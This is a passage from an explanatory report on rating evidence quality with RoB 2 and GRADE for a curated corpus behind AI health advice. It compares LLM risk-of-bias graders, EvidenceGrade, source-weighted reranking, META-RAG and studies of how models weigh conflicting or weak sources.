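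| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | Everyone knew their group. The researchers analysed all participants in the group they started in, but don't report whether people in usual care took up exercise programmes themselves | Some concerns |
| 3. Missing outcome data | 12 of the 60 people in the exercise group never returned the questionnaire, mostly because they felt worse and stopped | High |
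| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Participants scored their own fatigue and knew whether they had exercised | Some concerns or high, depending on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that this swayed the scores |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | The trial register lists the same questionnaire at the same date | Low |

The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain's rating, so this result is at high risk of bias. A reviewer can also judge the overall risk to be high when several domains have "some concerns".

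The same paper reports hospital admissions, which the researchers took from national records for all 120 people. No data are missing, and the clerks who kept the records did not know who had exercised. For this outcome, domains 3 and 4 are at low risk, and the overall rating improves to "some concerns". The fatigue result is still at "high risk", so a curator who gives the whole paper either rating will mislabel one of the two results.

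The rating also depends on whether the reviewer wants to know the effect of being assigned to a treatment or the effect of sticking to it. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, took 20 trials from Cochrane reviews that asked about sticking to treatment. Their team and the Cochrane reviewers both rated all 20 at high risk, mainly because the trial reports contained so little about adherence. Someone who asks an advice system "will this help if I keep it up?" is asking about the effect of sticking to treatment, so a rating for the effect of assignment could be misleading. RoB 2 also has no domain for industry funding, so that needs a separate check.

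### GRADE

The GRADE Working Group, an informal collaboration that began in 2000, developed GRADE to replace a confusing mixture of grading systems. The group's *What is GRADE?* now calls it the standard in guideline development. Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one level for each serious problem, or by two for a very serious one.

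Say the invented corpus has five trials of supervised exercise that measured fatigue in adults. A reviewer would consider the five reasons for lowering the rating as follows.

- **Risk of bias.** Most of the trials share the problem with self-scored fatigue, so the reviewer lowers the rating to moderate.
- **Inconsistency.** All five trials found benefits of similar size, so nothing changes.
- **Indirectness.** The trials studied the kind of people and programmes that the question is about, so nothing changes.
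- **Imprecision.** The trials had only 300 participants between them, and the true benefit could plausibly be anything from trivial to large. The rating falls to low.
- **Publication bias.** The trial registers show no finished trials that went unpublished, so the rating stays at low.

If a fifteen-year-old asks the same question, the certainty of evidence from the same five trials falls to very low, because none of them included teenagers and the evidence is therefore indirect. A curator who stores the rating "low" with the trials must also store the question it applies to.

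Reviewers can raise a rating for three reasons, which they apply mostly to observational studies. The first is a very large effect, and the second is a dose–response pattern, for example if people who exceed their limits by more have worse relapses. The third is that any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to the sickest patients and those patients still recovered faster, the treatment probably works at least as well as the figures suggest.

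BMJ Best Practice warns that GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. GRADE provides a record of their steps, so a reader can see where they disagreed.

### How well people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

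Here *Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 70% of ratings and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Reviewers often disagree about risk of bias. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates of raw agreement that range from 16% to 81%. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical κ between trained reviewers using RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20.

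Some of this disagreement arises because review teams follow unwritten rules of their own. Huang and colleagues found that some Cochrane reviewers had assumed proper randomisation because the investigators were experienced, although the report didn't describe the method. They also found that teams differed in how they treated patients' own symptom scores when the staff collecting them were blinded but the patients were not. A curator can settle such points in the protocol, which seems to help. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which agreement on RoB 2 was −0.15 before the raters had a written guide to applying it, and 0.42 on the last 11 studies they rated.

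However, a team that shares an approach may still disagree with another team. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had three people rate 50 trials that published reviews had already rated. Within the panel, overall ratings matched 70% of the time (κ 0.56). The panel's final ratings matched the published ones only 54% of the time (κ 0.36), and the panel rated 11 trials at high risk, compared with six in the published reviews. The same trials could therefore have quite different grades in two corpora, even if both had careful graders.

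### Language models as graders

The six studies in the table below compared language models' ratings with human ratings. RoB 1 is Cochrane's original tool from 2011. ROBUST-RCT is a simpler tool from 2025 with six items.

| Study | Models | Trials and tool | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40, RoB 2 | 57.5% (effect of assignment) and 70% (effect of adhering) | Not given |
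| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | 50.7% | 0.22 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3, Gemini Flash 2.0 | 100, RoB 1 | Not given | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | The same four | 100, RoB 2 | Not given | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Vidor and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | 9, ROBUST-RCT | 80% to 87%, with part credit for near misses | 0.46 to 0.69 on AC2, a different measure |
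| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | 50, RoB 2 | 46% with the panel, 36% with published reviews | 0.23 and 0.14 |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29, RoB 2 | 74.5% averaged over domains; 79% and 86% overall in two runs | Not given |

The percentages overstate how well the models judge risk of bias. Both human teams rated all 20 of Huang and colleagues' trials on adherence as high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored 100%, compared with Claude's 70%. For the effect of assignment, Cochrane had rated 12 of 20 trials as "some concerns", so always giving that answer would have scored 60%, slightly more than Claude. Lai and colleagues got higher figures partly because they merged "some concerns" with "high risk", leaving only two possible answers.

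AC2 also tends to be higher than κ when most ratings fall into one category. On RoB 1, the four models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study scored 0.51 to 0.55 on AC2 but only 0.27 to 0.39 on κ for the same ratings. The results from Vidor and colleagues are therefore less impressive than they seem beside the others, and they come from a very small sample of nine trials.

Most errors overstated the risk of bias. Gandhi and colleagues' ratings for each trial show that o3 rated 17 trials at high risk, including five of the 11 that the panel considered high risk and 12 others. Both groups of people rated a 2020 trial by Kim and colleagues at low risk in every domain, while o3 rated it at high risk in four of the five. Agreement on an overall rating can also hide disagreement about the reasons. The panel and o3 both rated a 2011 trial by Grob and colleagues at high risk overall, and each found three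 domains at high risk, but they agreed on only two of those domains. Gemini Flash 2.0, by contrast, tended to understate risk, identifying just 5% of the high-risk trials in Nyrhi and colleagues' RoB 2 sample.

Models get better results with checklists. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models were right more than 85% of the time with a modified version of Cochrane's first tool, which relies on explicit statements in the text. A model can look up whether a report mentions a central randomisation office. RoB 2 also requires a judgement about whether missing data probably depended on how ill people were, or whether knowing the treatment probably changed an answer, and the report seldom gives enough information to decide. Lai and colleagues examined 74 discrepancies between a model and Cochrane reviewers. In 55, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but drawn a different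 conclusion, and in the other 19 it had failed to find the right information.

Nyrhi and colleagues used different trials for each tool and calculated κ from seven domains for RoB 1 but from the overall rating for RoB 2, so the gap they found may not be due to the tools alone. Other results, however, suggest that raters agree more when they use simpler tools. Three medical students using ROBUST-RCT reached a κ of 0.49, against 0.16 in an earlier study of RoB 2. Vidor and colleagues caution that raters who agree more are not necessarily better at detecting bias. For example, a checklist could raise agreement by leaving out the hard questions.

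All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the figures probably understate how well a curator could do with a model today. But human disagreement limits what any such test can show. If two competent teams agree on 54% of trials, a model that matched one team perfectly would still agree with the other on only 54%.

In the meantime, a curator could have a model answer the signalling questions and quote the relevant passages, use ordinary software to apply RoB 2's decision tree, and have people decide the questions that call for "probably yes" or "probably no". Huang and colleagues' model answered 83.2% of signalling questions correctly. When they applied the decision tree to those answers instead of asking the model for a verdict, agreement on the overall rating rose from 70% to 90% for adherence, but only from 57.5% to 62.5% for assignment. Dividing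 the work this way would save considerable time, because the model needed 1.9 minutes per trial and a human reviewer needed 31.5. If the invented corpus held 40 trials with two important results each, one person taking 31.5 minutes per result would need about 42 hours to rate them all, and two independent raters would need 84 hours between them.

### EvidenceGrade

GRADE is harder to automate than RoB 2, because risk of bias is only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers the literature up to February 2025 and identifies 12 tools. Most assessed risk of bias, only three rated the quality of a body of evidence, and none was fully automatic. The GRADE Working Group has since published its plans for automation in *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026).

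In July 2026 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search engine and chatbot, launched EvidenceGrade, a feature that gives a letter grade to the evidence behind every gradable answer. More than 690,000 US physicians use OpenEvidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. The developers trained the model to weigh study design, consistency, precision and how directly the evidence applies.

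| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question: randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limits, such as small samples or observational evidence on a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or better designs with several serious flaws |
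| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

These grades differ from GRADE ratings. A cohort study can earn an A, whereas observational evidence in GRADE starts at low and needs a special reason to rise. Strong recommendations are an even less reliable sign of good evidence. Mount Sinai's *Evidence Grades* describes a GRADE scheme in which guideline panels rate the strength of a recommendation with a number and the quality of the evidence with a separate letter. A panel may strongly recommend something on weak evidence, for instance when the alternative is death, and by Nadler's description such a guideline might still support an A.

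OpenEvidence (2026) announced the feature as "a starting point" and a complement to formal reviews, which exist for only a fraction of clinicians' questions. The announcement includes no accuracy figures or comparison with trained GRADE raters, and refers readers to the company's own account of the method. According to *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, published by iatroX, which has a competing product, OpenEvidence acknowledges in that account that retrieval may miss relevant studies, especially negative ones, and that the system may count several papers on the same patients as independent support. It may also count a trial twice if an answer cites both the trial and a meta-analysis that includes it. A curator who gives all reports of a study the same identifier would reduce the double counting, but no grade can account for studies that the search didn't find.

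No one seems to have published a validation of the grades yet. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations of the system, predates them. It found no fabricated citations, but it did find cases where the system cited papers accurately and misinterpreted them. Grading the cited papers wouldn't reveal those errors. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* proposes comparing the grades with those of several GRADE-trained reviewers for each outcome, and testing whether doctors who see an A become less likely to open the source. The second test matters as much as the first because even an accurate grade could do harm if it discouraged doctors from checking the source.

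### Exercise for ME/CFS

ME/CFS is a long-term illness in which exertion can worsen symptoms, often for days. Two respected bodies assessed overlapping sets of exercise therapy trials and reached different conclusions. In its 2019 review, Cochrane concluded that exercise probably reduces fatigue and rated the evidence as moderate certainty. In 2021 NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, rated the evidence as low or very low and advised against graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in fixed steps. Three clinicians on its guideline committee resigned in protest, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*.

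Much of the dispute comes down to two GRADE judgements, the first of which concerns risk of bias. Tufts University's *Summary of Systematic Review on Exercise Therapy for CFS* (2025) lists the inability to blind patients and clinicians among the problems with the trials. *Cochrane review of exercise therapy for CFS*, a patient forum's history, summarises the critic Michiel Tack's argument that the benefits were small, faded by follow-up and conflicted with objective measurements, so bias from the lack of blinding explains them better than a real effect. On the other side, nobody can blind a person to exercise, and only the patient can report fatigue. If reviewers always lowered the rating heavily for this, hardly any rehabilitation treatment could be rated highly.

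The second judgement concerns indirectness. Cochrane's *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome* notes that the trials recruited people under older diagnostic criteria, either the 1994 or the "Oxford" criteria. Neither set requires worsening after exertion, which NICE treats as essential to the diagnosis, so NICE counted such trials as indirect evidence. A reviewer who thinks the older criteria pick out much the same patients would see no reason to lower the rating.

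Cochrane announced an update when it published the 2019 version, but cancelled it in December 2024. In *Update on ‘Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome’*, it attributed the cancellation to too little new research and a lack of resources. Its independent advisory group had formally advised it to mark the review as out of date, and protested when it refused. In *Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy* (2025), Retraction Watch reported on a petition against the review. The petition's supporters argue that many people with long COVID also meet the criteria for ME/CFS. In March 2025 the review was still in place, with an editorial note stating that its searches ended in May 2014 and that the update project had been discontinued. Candish (2025) reproduces the note in *Some small changes for the better*. The review's citation is dated 2024 because Cochrane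 reissued it with a note about the cancellation, so a curator who filters by publication date would take it for recent evidence.

The invented health service can't avoid this dispute, since its users ask about exercise and relapse. If it stored only Cochrane's rating, or only NICE's, it would be taking a side without telling anyone. Averaging the two would produce a rating that neither body supports. It would do better to store both, with the date of the last search, the diagnostic criteria and the reasons for each downgrade, so that it can explain the disagreement in its answers.

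### Guidelines, official pages and news reports

Many documents in a corpus report no study of their own. A guideline, for example, usually contains dozens of recommendations based on evidence of very different quality. A curator should store the panel's grade for each one, along with the name of the scale, because the same letter can mean different things on different scales. The US Preventive Services Task Force gives screening for pancreatic cancer a D, which means it recommends against screening and may have good evidence for doing so. In EvidenceGrade, a D means there is hardly any evidence. A curator can also score the guideline on how the panel worked, using a checklist for guideline development such as AGREE II, but a well-run panel may still have had only weak trials to go on.

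For an official page, the curator can record who issued it, which country it covers, whether it is still in force, and whether it names its evidence. If the page sets a rule, such as how long sick pay lasts, the curator needs only these facts. If it makes a claim about what works, the curator needs to rate that claim by the studies behind it, not by the authority of the issuing body. When a journalist writes that a trial found exercise safe, the curator should likewise find the trial and rate its result. When the news report is itself the evidence, for instance that a regulator opened an investigation, the curator can check whether it names its sources, whether other outlets confirmed it independently, and whether the publisher has corrected it.

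No accepted scale seems to exist for combining such checks into one grade, and a curator who invents one risks ranking a statute below a weak trial. OpenEvidence's separate U is a useful precedent, because "not gradable" and "weak evidence" call for different wording in an answer. This distinction also matters in law and personal finance, where GRADE can work when a question is about the effect of something, such as whether debt counselling reduces arrears. Most of the evidence will be observational and start at low certainty, and the curator will probably have to grade it by hand, since Huang, Deng and their co-authors found few automated tools in use outside medicine.

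## Using the grades when the system retrieves and answers

Once a curator has graded the documents in a corpus, the system can exclude those with poor grades, rank them lower, or show the grades to the model and the user. The choice matters most when only weak evidence exists on a question, as is the case for many questions about a new illness.

### When only weak evidence exists

Suppose a user of the invented exercise service asks whether it is safe to swim a month after a relapse. The corpus has only three documents on this, two small cohort studies and a patient survey, and their findings are all at high risk of bias.

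| Use of the grade | What the model receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the documents | Nothing about swimming after a relapse | The model answers from its original training, or from trials of other exercise in healthier people |
| Lower their rank | The same three documents in the same order, unless better-graded documents on other subjects overtake them | The answer gives no sign that the evidence is weak |
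| Show the grade | The three documents, each marked as high risk | The model may ignore the marks, and the user may not understand them |

Excluding the documents probably costs the most here, because whatever the model learned in training has no grade at all.

Reviewers have the same problem. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning*, a review of whether people learn movements better by practising them in mixed order, rated no study as strong and only two as moderate. The reviewers kept the weak studies because excluding them would have left only those two. *Targeted school‐based interventions for improving reading and mathematics* excluded 257 eligible studies from its analysis because the reviewers judged all their usable results "more likely to mislead than inform". That review could be strict because it still had 205 studies.

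*RoB-2 Help Desk*, a collection of answers to reviewers' questions, advises restricting an analysis to low-risk studies only if there are enough of them, and ideally making that decision in the protocol. Cochrane's *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies* encourages reviewers who restrict their main analysis to add a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusions would change if other studies were included. A curator can similarly run a fixed set of test questions with and without the weak documents and publish the answers that change. The protocol could also have the system use weak documents, clearly marked, when a search of the better ones finds nothing relevant.

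### Source weights

A source weight is a number that raises or lowers a document's rank according to its type or quality. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested about the simplest version possible, which multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × source weight

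The system gives peer-reviewed papers a weight of 0.95, government documents 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. If a user post has a similarity to the question of 0.82 and a peer-reviewed paper has 0.55, the post ranks first on similarity alone. With the weights, the post scores 0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33 and the paper scores 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, so the paper ranks first. The system applies the weights only to the 15 documents most similar to the question and gives the model the top five, so a paper ranked sixteenth on similarity never reaches the model, whatever its weight.

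These weights strongly affect the ranking. A user post has to be about 2.4 times as similar to the question as a peer-reviewed paper to rank above it, which will rarely happen among 15 close matches. In the invented corpus, a patient organisation's report on swimming after a relapse, with a similarity of 0.70, would score 0.49 and rank below a trial of indoor cycling that scores 0.52. The trial would have the same weight of 0.95 even if half its participants had dropped out, because the weight depends on the type of source, not the quality of the study.

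Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to contain false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted documents fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

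The researchers set the weights by hand, ran no significance test and call the results exploratory. The rise in relevance may come mainly from how they built the test corpus. They counted a document as relevant if it matched the topic, whatever its source, so weights that ignore the topic can improve the score only if the low-weight documents happen to be off topic more often. The result for planted documents is discouraging, because all ten were labelled as user-generated or AI-generated and the weights should have pushed them down. An attacker could avoid even this penalty by labelling a false document as peer-reviewed. This should be harder in a curated corpus, where a person checks each document's type instead of accepting its label.

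On four of the questions, the researchers also varied the gap between the highest and lowest weights. A gap of 0.25 raised the share of relevant documents from 0.50 to 0.55, and gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. So the exact weights may matter less than whether the gap is wide enough to override similarity.

Another version adjusted the weights after each question, using simulated feedback based on the correct answers. A working system has no such feedback, so the researchers suggest using signals such as user engagement or expert annotation. If the signal is whether people liked the answer, the weights will drift towards sources that say what people want to hear. A curator should therefore fix the weights in the protocol and log any change, as with the inclusion criteria.

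Reviewers disagree about whether to use numerical weights for quality. An older edition of Cochrane's handbook "emphatically discouraged" scales that reduce a trial's quality to one score. A trial with a fatal flaw can still score well if it does well on everything else. *Exploring the prevalence of childhood adversity among university students* nevertheless weighted each study by its quality score divided by the maximum of six. Two studies received weights of only 0.17, so the reviewers also ran analyses without them and published both sets of results. A curator who uses source weights could at least make a similar comparison with the test questions to find out which answers depend on the weights.

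### META-RAG

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, tried to copy more of what reviewers do. Their system answers medical exam questions, drawing on more than four million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research.

1. It retrieves 15 articles by similarity.
2. It gives each article 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then answers three questions about the study's methods, and the result is a reliability score.
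3. A heterogeneity filter removes articles that disagree with the others, unless their reliability score is high enough.
4. A language model compares the patient in the question with the population, treatment and outcomes in each article. The final ranking score is the square of the reliability score multiplied by this match.

#### The filter on five articles

The filter uses a formula from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. The formula estimates the between-study variance, τ², which measures how much results differ beyond what chance would produce. In META-RAG, a language model labels each article as supporting a claim (*y* = 1), opposing it (*y* = 0) or irrelevant.

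Take the claim that supervised exercise reduces fatigue in long COVID, and suppose that four articles support it and one opposes it. Each has a variance *v* of 0.1 and therefore a weight *w* = 1/*v* = 10. The average of the five labels is 0.8, and the calculation runs as follows:

*Q* = Σ*w*(*y* − 0.8)² = 10 × (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) = 8

τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*) = (8 − 4) / (50 − 10) = 0.1

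Here *k* is the number of articles. The system then leaves out one article at a time and recalculates τ². Without the dissenting article, the other four agree perfectly and τ² falls to 0. Without one of the supporting articles, τ² rises to 0.15.

An article passes automatically if leaving it out reduces τ² by less than a set share. Otherwise it has to exceed a minimum reliability score. All four supporting articles therefore pass however unreliable they are, and only the dissenting article has to exceed the minimum score.

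#### Why the filter breaks the reviewers' rule

The filter holds an article to a higher standard because of its findings, which violates the rule against selecting by result. The trial whose result conflicts with the others might be the only one of the five that included people who relapse after exertion. Reviewers would look for such an explanation and, if they found none, lower the GRADE certainty rating for inconsistency. META-RAG may instead remove the trial, so the model receives four articles that agree and nothing that would lead it to express doubt.

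In principle, the filter isn't biased towards either side, since it would apply the same test to a lone favourable source among four unfavourable ones. But where there is publication bias, the lone source that disagrees with the rest will more often be unfavourable.

Sun and colleagues also give every article the same variance, because most studies don't report the figures needed to calculate it. As a result, a dissenting trial of 3,000 people counts no more than a supporting trial of 30. The variance they choose determines whether the articles count as disagreeing. With a variance of 0.2 in the example, τ² would be 0 from the start and the filter would remove nothing.

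In the exam questions, the system treats each possible answer as a separate claim and keeps any article that passes for at least one of them. An article removed for disagreeing with one answer can therefore be kept under another. People asking for advice don't usually supply a list of answers, so this safeguard would often be missing. A simple fix would be to apply the minimum reliability score to all five articles, whatever they found.

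#### How much it helped

Sun and colleagues report an accuracy gain of up to 11.4 percentage points for one small model, Llama-3.0-8B, on 300 exam questions.

| What the model received | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Articles chosen by META-RAG | 44.0% |
| No articles | 38.7% |
| Articles the model had ranked itself | 38.0% |
| Articles picked by similarity | 32.6% |

The 11.4-point gain is over articles picked by similarity, which made the model less accurate than having no articles. The gain over no articles was only 5.3 points, and some of that could be chance because the test had 300 questions. META-RAG also had a small advantage because its figure is the best of four runs, with one to four articles each. In a larger test with 5,000 questions and Qwen2.5 models, using META-RAG instead of no articles raised accuracy by 2.3 points with the largest model and 0.5 points with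 a medium-sized one, but lowered it by 4.3 points with one of the small models.

Removing the heterogeneity filter cut Llama's accuracy from 44.0% to 38.7%, so the filter may well help on exams. But an exam question has one agreed answer, which most published articles presumably support, so filtering out dissenting articles will often remove errors. On a disputed subject such as exercise after long COVID, the filter could remove a warning that turns out to be right. Removing the match to the patient instead cut accuracy more, to 34.7%. This is encouraging for curators, because matching doesn't break the rule: it depends on who and what a study examined, not on its findings.

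### Whether models take account of the source

Showing grades to a model helps only if they change its answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. They measured how the answers shifted when each table came with a fictional source. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both agencies and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts.

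Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed the same social media table twice, from the same account, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table. Naming two accounts above a single copy had much less effect, so repeated text mattered more than the number of sources. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

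A curator can address this with less effort by removing duplicates before they reach the model. If all reports of a trial share an identifier, the system can pass on only the most relevant report. Copied web pages need the same treatment, because ten clinics that repeat one leaflet could outweigh a better source even if every grade is correct.

Models give much less weight to whether a study is sound. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models read workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described its method and sometimes added statistics. In some versions the statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. Impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Yet when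 asked to review that source's claim alone, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, although they often missed a subtler error.

Warnings in the prompt tended to reduce reliance on good evidence as well as bad. Pradhan and Goley tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, and concluded that no model became selectively sceptical. Their figures for GPT-5.4 are a little more encouraging, since the checklist lowered that model's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04, on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source completely). The contrast between reviewing a claim alone and weighing it against others is still a good reason to grade documents one at a time, before anyone asks a question.

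Medical tests gave similar results. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions and the trials behind them from Cochrane reviews, then replaced the treatment with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models largely drew the same conclusions as they had for the real treatment, even when the substitute was something like heroin. When prompted to be sceptical, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for real treatments, but the average difference was below 13 percentage points for every model.

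Real but weak evidence also causes problems. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. The best model, DeepSeek V3, reached the reviewers' conclusion on 62.4% of questions. It matched their conclusion 92.5% of the time when each study separately pointed to it, but only 41.2% of the time when none did. DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study pointed to, which may exaggerate the gap. Across all the models, accuracy was lowest when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain. Asking the models to describe each study's design and grade the evidence did not correct their lack of scepticism.

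### Labels for the model and the user

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested reliability labels directly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They replaced the correct answers in web search results with plausible false ones, added a label, and told six models to consider it.

| Label on the false results | Answers that repeated the false information |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| High reliability | 74.9% |
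| Low reliability | 70.3% |

A "low" label therefore prevented only about one false answer in fifteen. The test was harsh because the false answer replaced the true one throughout the results, so the models could draw the true answer only from their training. This resembles cases where only weak evidence exists. Labels may work better when they differ between conflicting passages, as the source names did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

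Telling the models to check conflicting results with further searches worked about as well as the "low" label, cutting the rate to 70.0% without making them less accurate when the results were correct. Telling them to compare the results with what they already knew cut it to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. More capable models did better, but when tested without labels on a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still repeated the false information about half the time.

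Across 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false material from a search or a calculation warned the user, although the conflict appeared in some models' reasoning. A curator should therefore not rely on the model to mention a grade. Ordinary software can print the stored grade next to each citation, whatever the model writes.

Asking the model to produce the grade while it answers is less promising. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) asked 22 open-weight models to state how strong the evidence was for thousands of medical claims, and their grades were no better than chance. The models saw only the claims, not the studies behind them, so this doesn't show that they would fail with the full papers. In a small experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model judge the trustworthiness of retrieved documents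 before it rewrote its answers, and its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

The label should be more specific than one letter for a whole document. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* stores the type of source, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields. For the question about swimming, a user might then see "patient survey, high risk of bias, no guideline covers this", which is more useful than a grade of D.

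*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides documents even further, into single statements, and has a language model score the credibility of each. The system outperformed earlier methods on three sets of questions with planted misinformation. Scoring each statement separately could prevent a bad result from getting a good grade because of a better result in the same paper. But the model scores what the statement claims, not how researchers arrived at it, so a surprising finding from a sound trial could get a low score. A curator could avoid this by attaching human reviewers' risk-of-bias rating for each result to the statements that report it.

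Much of the evidence on how models handle conflicting sources comes from general facts and business figures, so it probably applies to legal and financial advice too. Source weights are harder to transfer. A statute overrides a blog post however closely the post matches the question, so a system giving legal advice should first check which sources apply to the user's country and date, then rank them by authority instead of multiplying relevance by source weight. In personal finance, a bank's own documents need more than one weight, because they are authoritative on its charges but not on the merits of its funds.

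## Checking documents and curators for conflicts of interest

Many people who write, choose or deliver the documents behind AI advice have reasons to favour one source over another, much as a bank has a financial reason to praise its own funds. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of a secondary interest unduly influencing someone's judgement about a primary one. A researcher can therefore have a conflict without having done anything wrong.

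An interest can enter at four places, which the invented corpus on exercise with long COVID illustrates.

| Who has the interest | Invented example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The study's funder | A company that sells a rehabilitation app pays for a trial of the app | What the trial compares the app with, and whom it recruits |
| The document's author | A guideline author works as a paid consultant for the company | How strongly the guideline recommends apps |
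| The curator | A member of the health service's team led one of the candidate trials | Which criteria the corpus uses |
| The company that runs the system | The vendor sells advertising to the app's maker | Which passages reach the model, and what users see beside the answer |

Documents and curators need separate checks, because a guideline whose authors have no conflicts can still reach users through a system that advertisers fund.

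### Results of sponsored studies

The most thorough evidence on funders is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who funded them. The table gives risk ratios, which are the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

| Feature | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
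|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results for efficacy | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results for harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not given |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 | Not given |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

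A risk-of-bias grade would probably not reveal the difference. The reviewers found that sponsored studies were no worse at randomising participants, following them up or reporting all their outcomes, and were better at blinding. They concluded that standard tools can't explain the bias. Their searches ended in 2015, before RoB 2 was available, but it has no domain for funding either.

Sponsors can influence a well-run trial before it starts by choosing what to compare their product with. If an app's maker compares the app with a leaflet, the trial may get a perfect grade without showing whether the app works as well as a physiotherapist. Some of the difference in results between company-funded and other trials may not be bias, since companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

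The mismatch between results and conclusions is a particular problem for retrieval. A question such as "does the app help?" probably resembles the last sentence of an abstract more than a table of results, so a similarity search may tend to return the least trustworthy part of a sponsored paper. A curator could have the system include the corresponding results whenever it retrieves a conclusion.

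### Limits on funded reviewers and panel members

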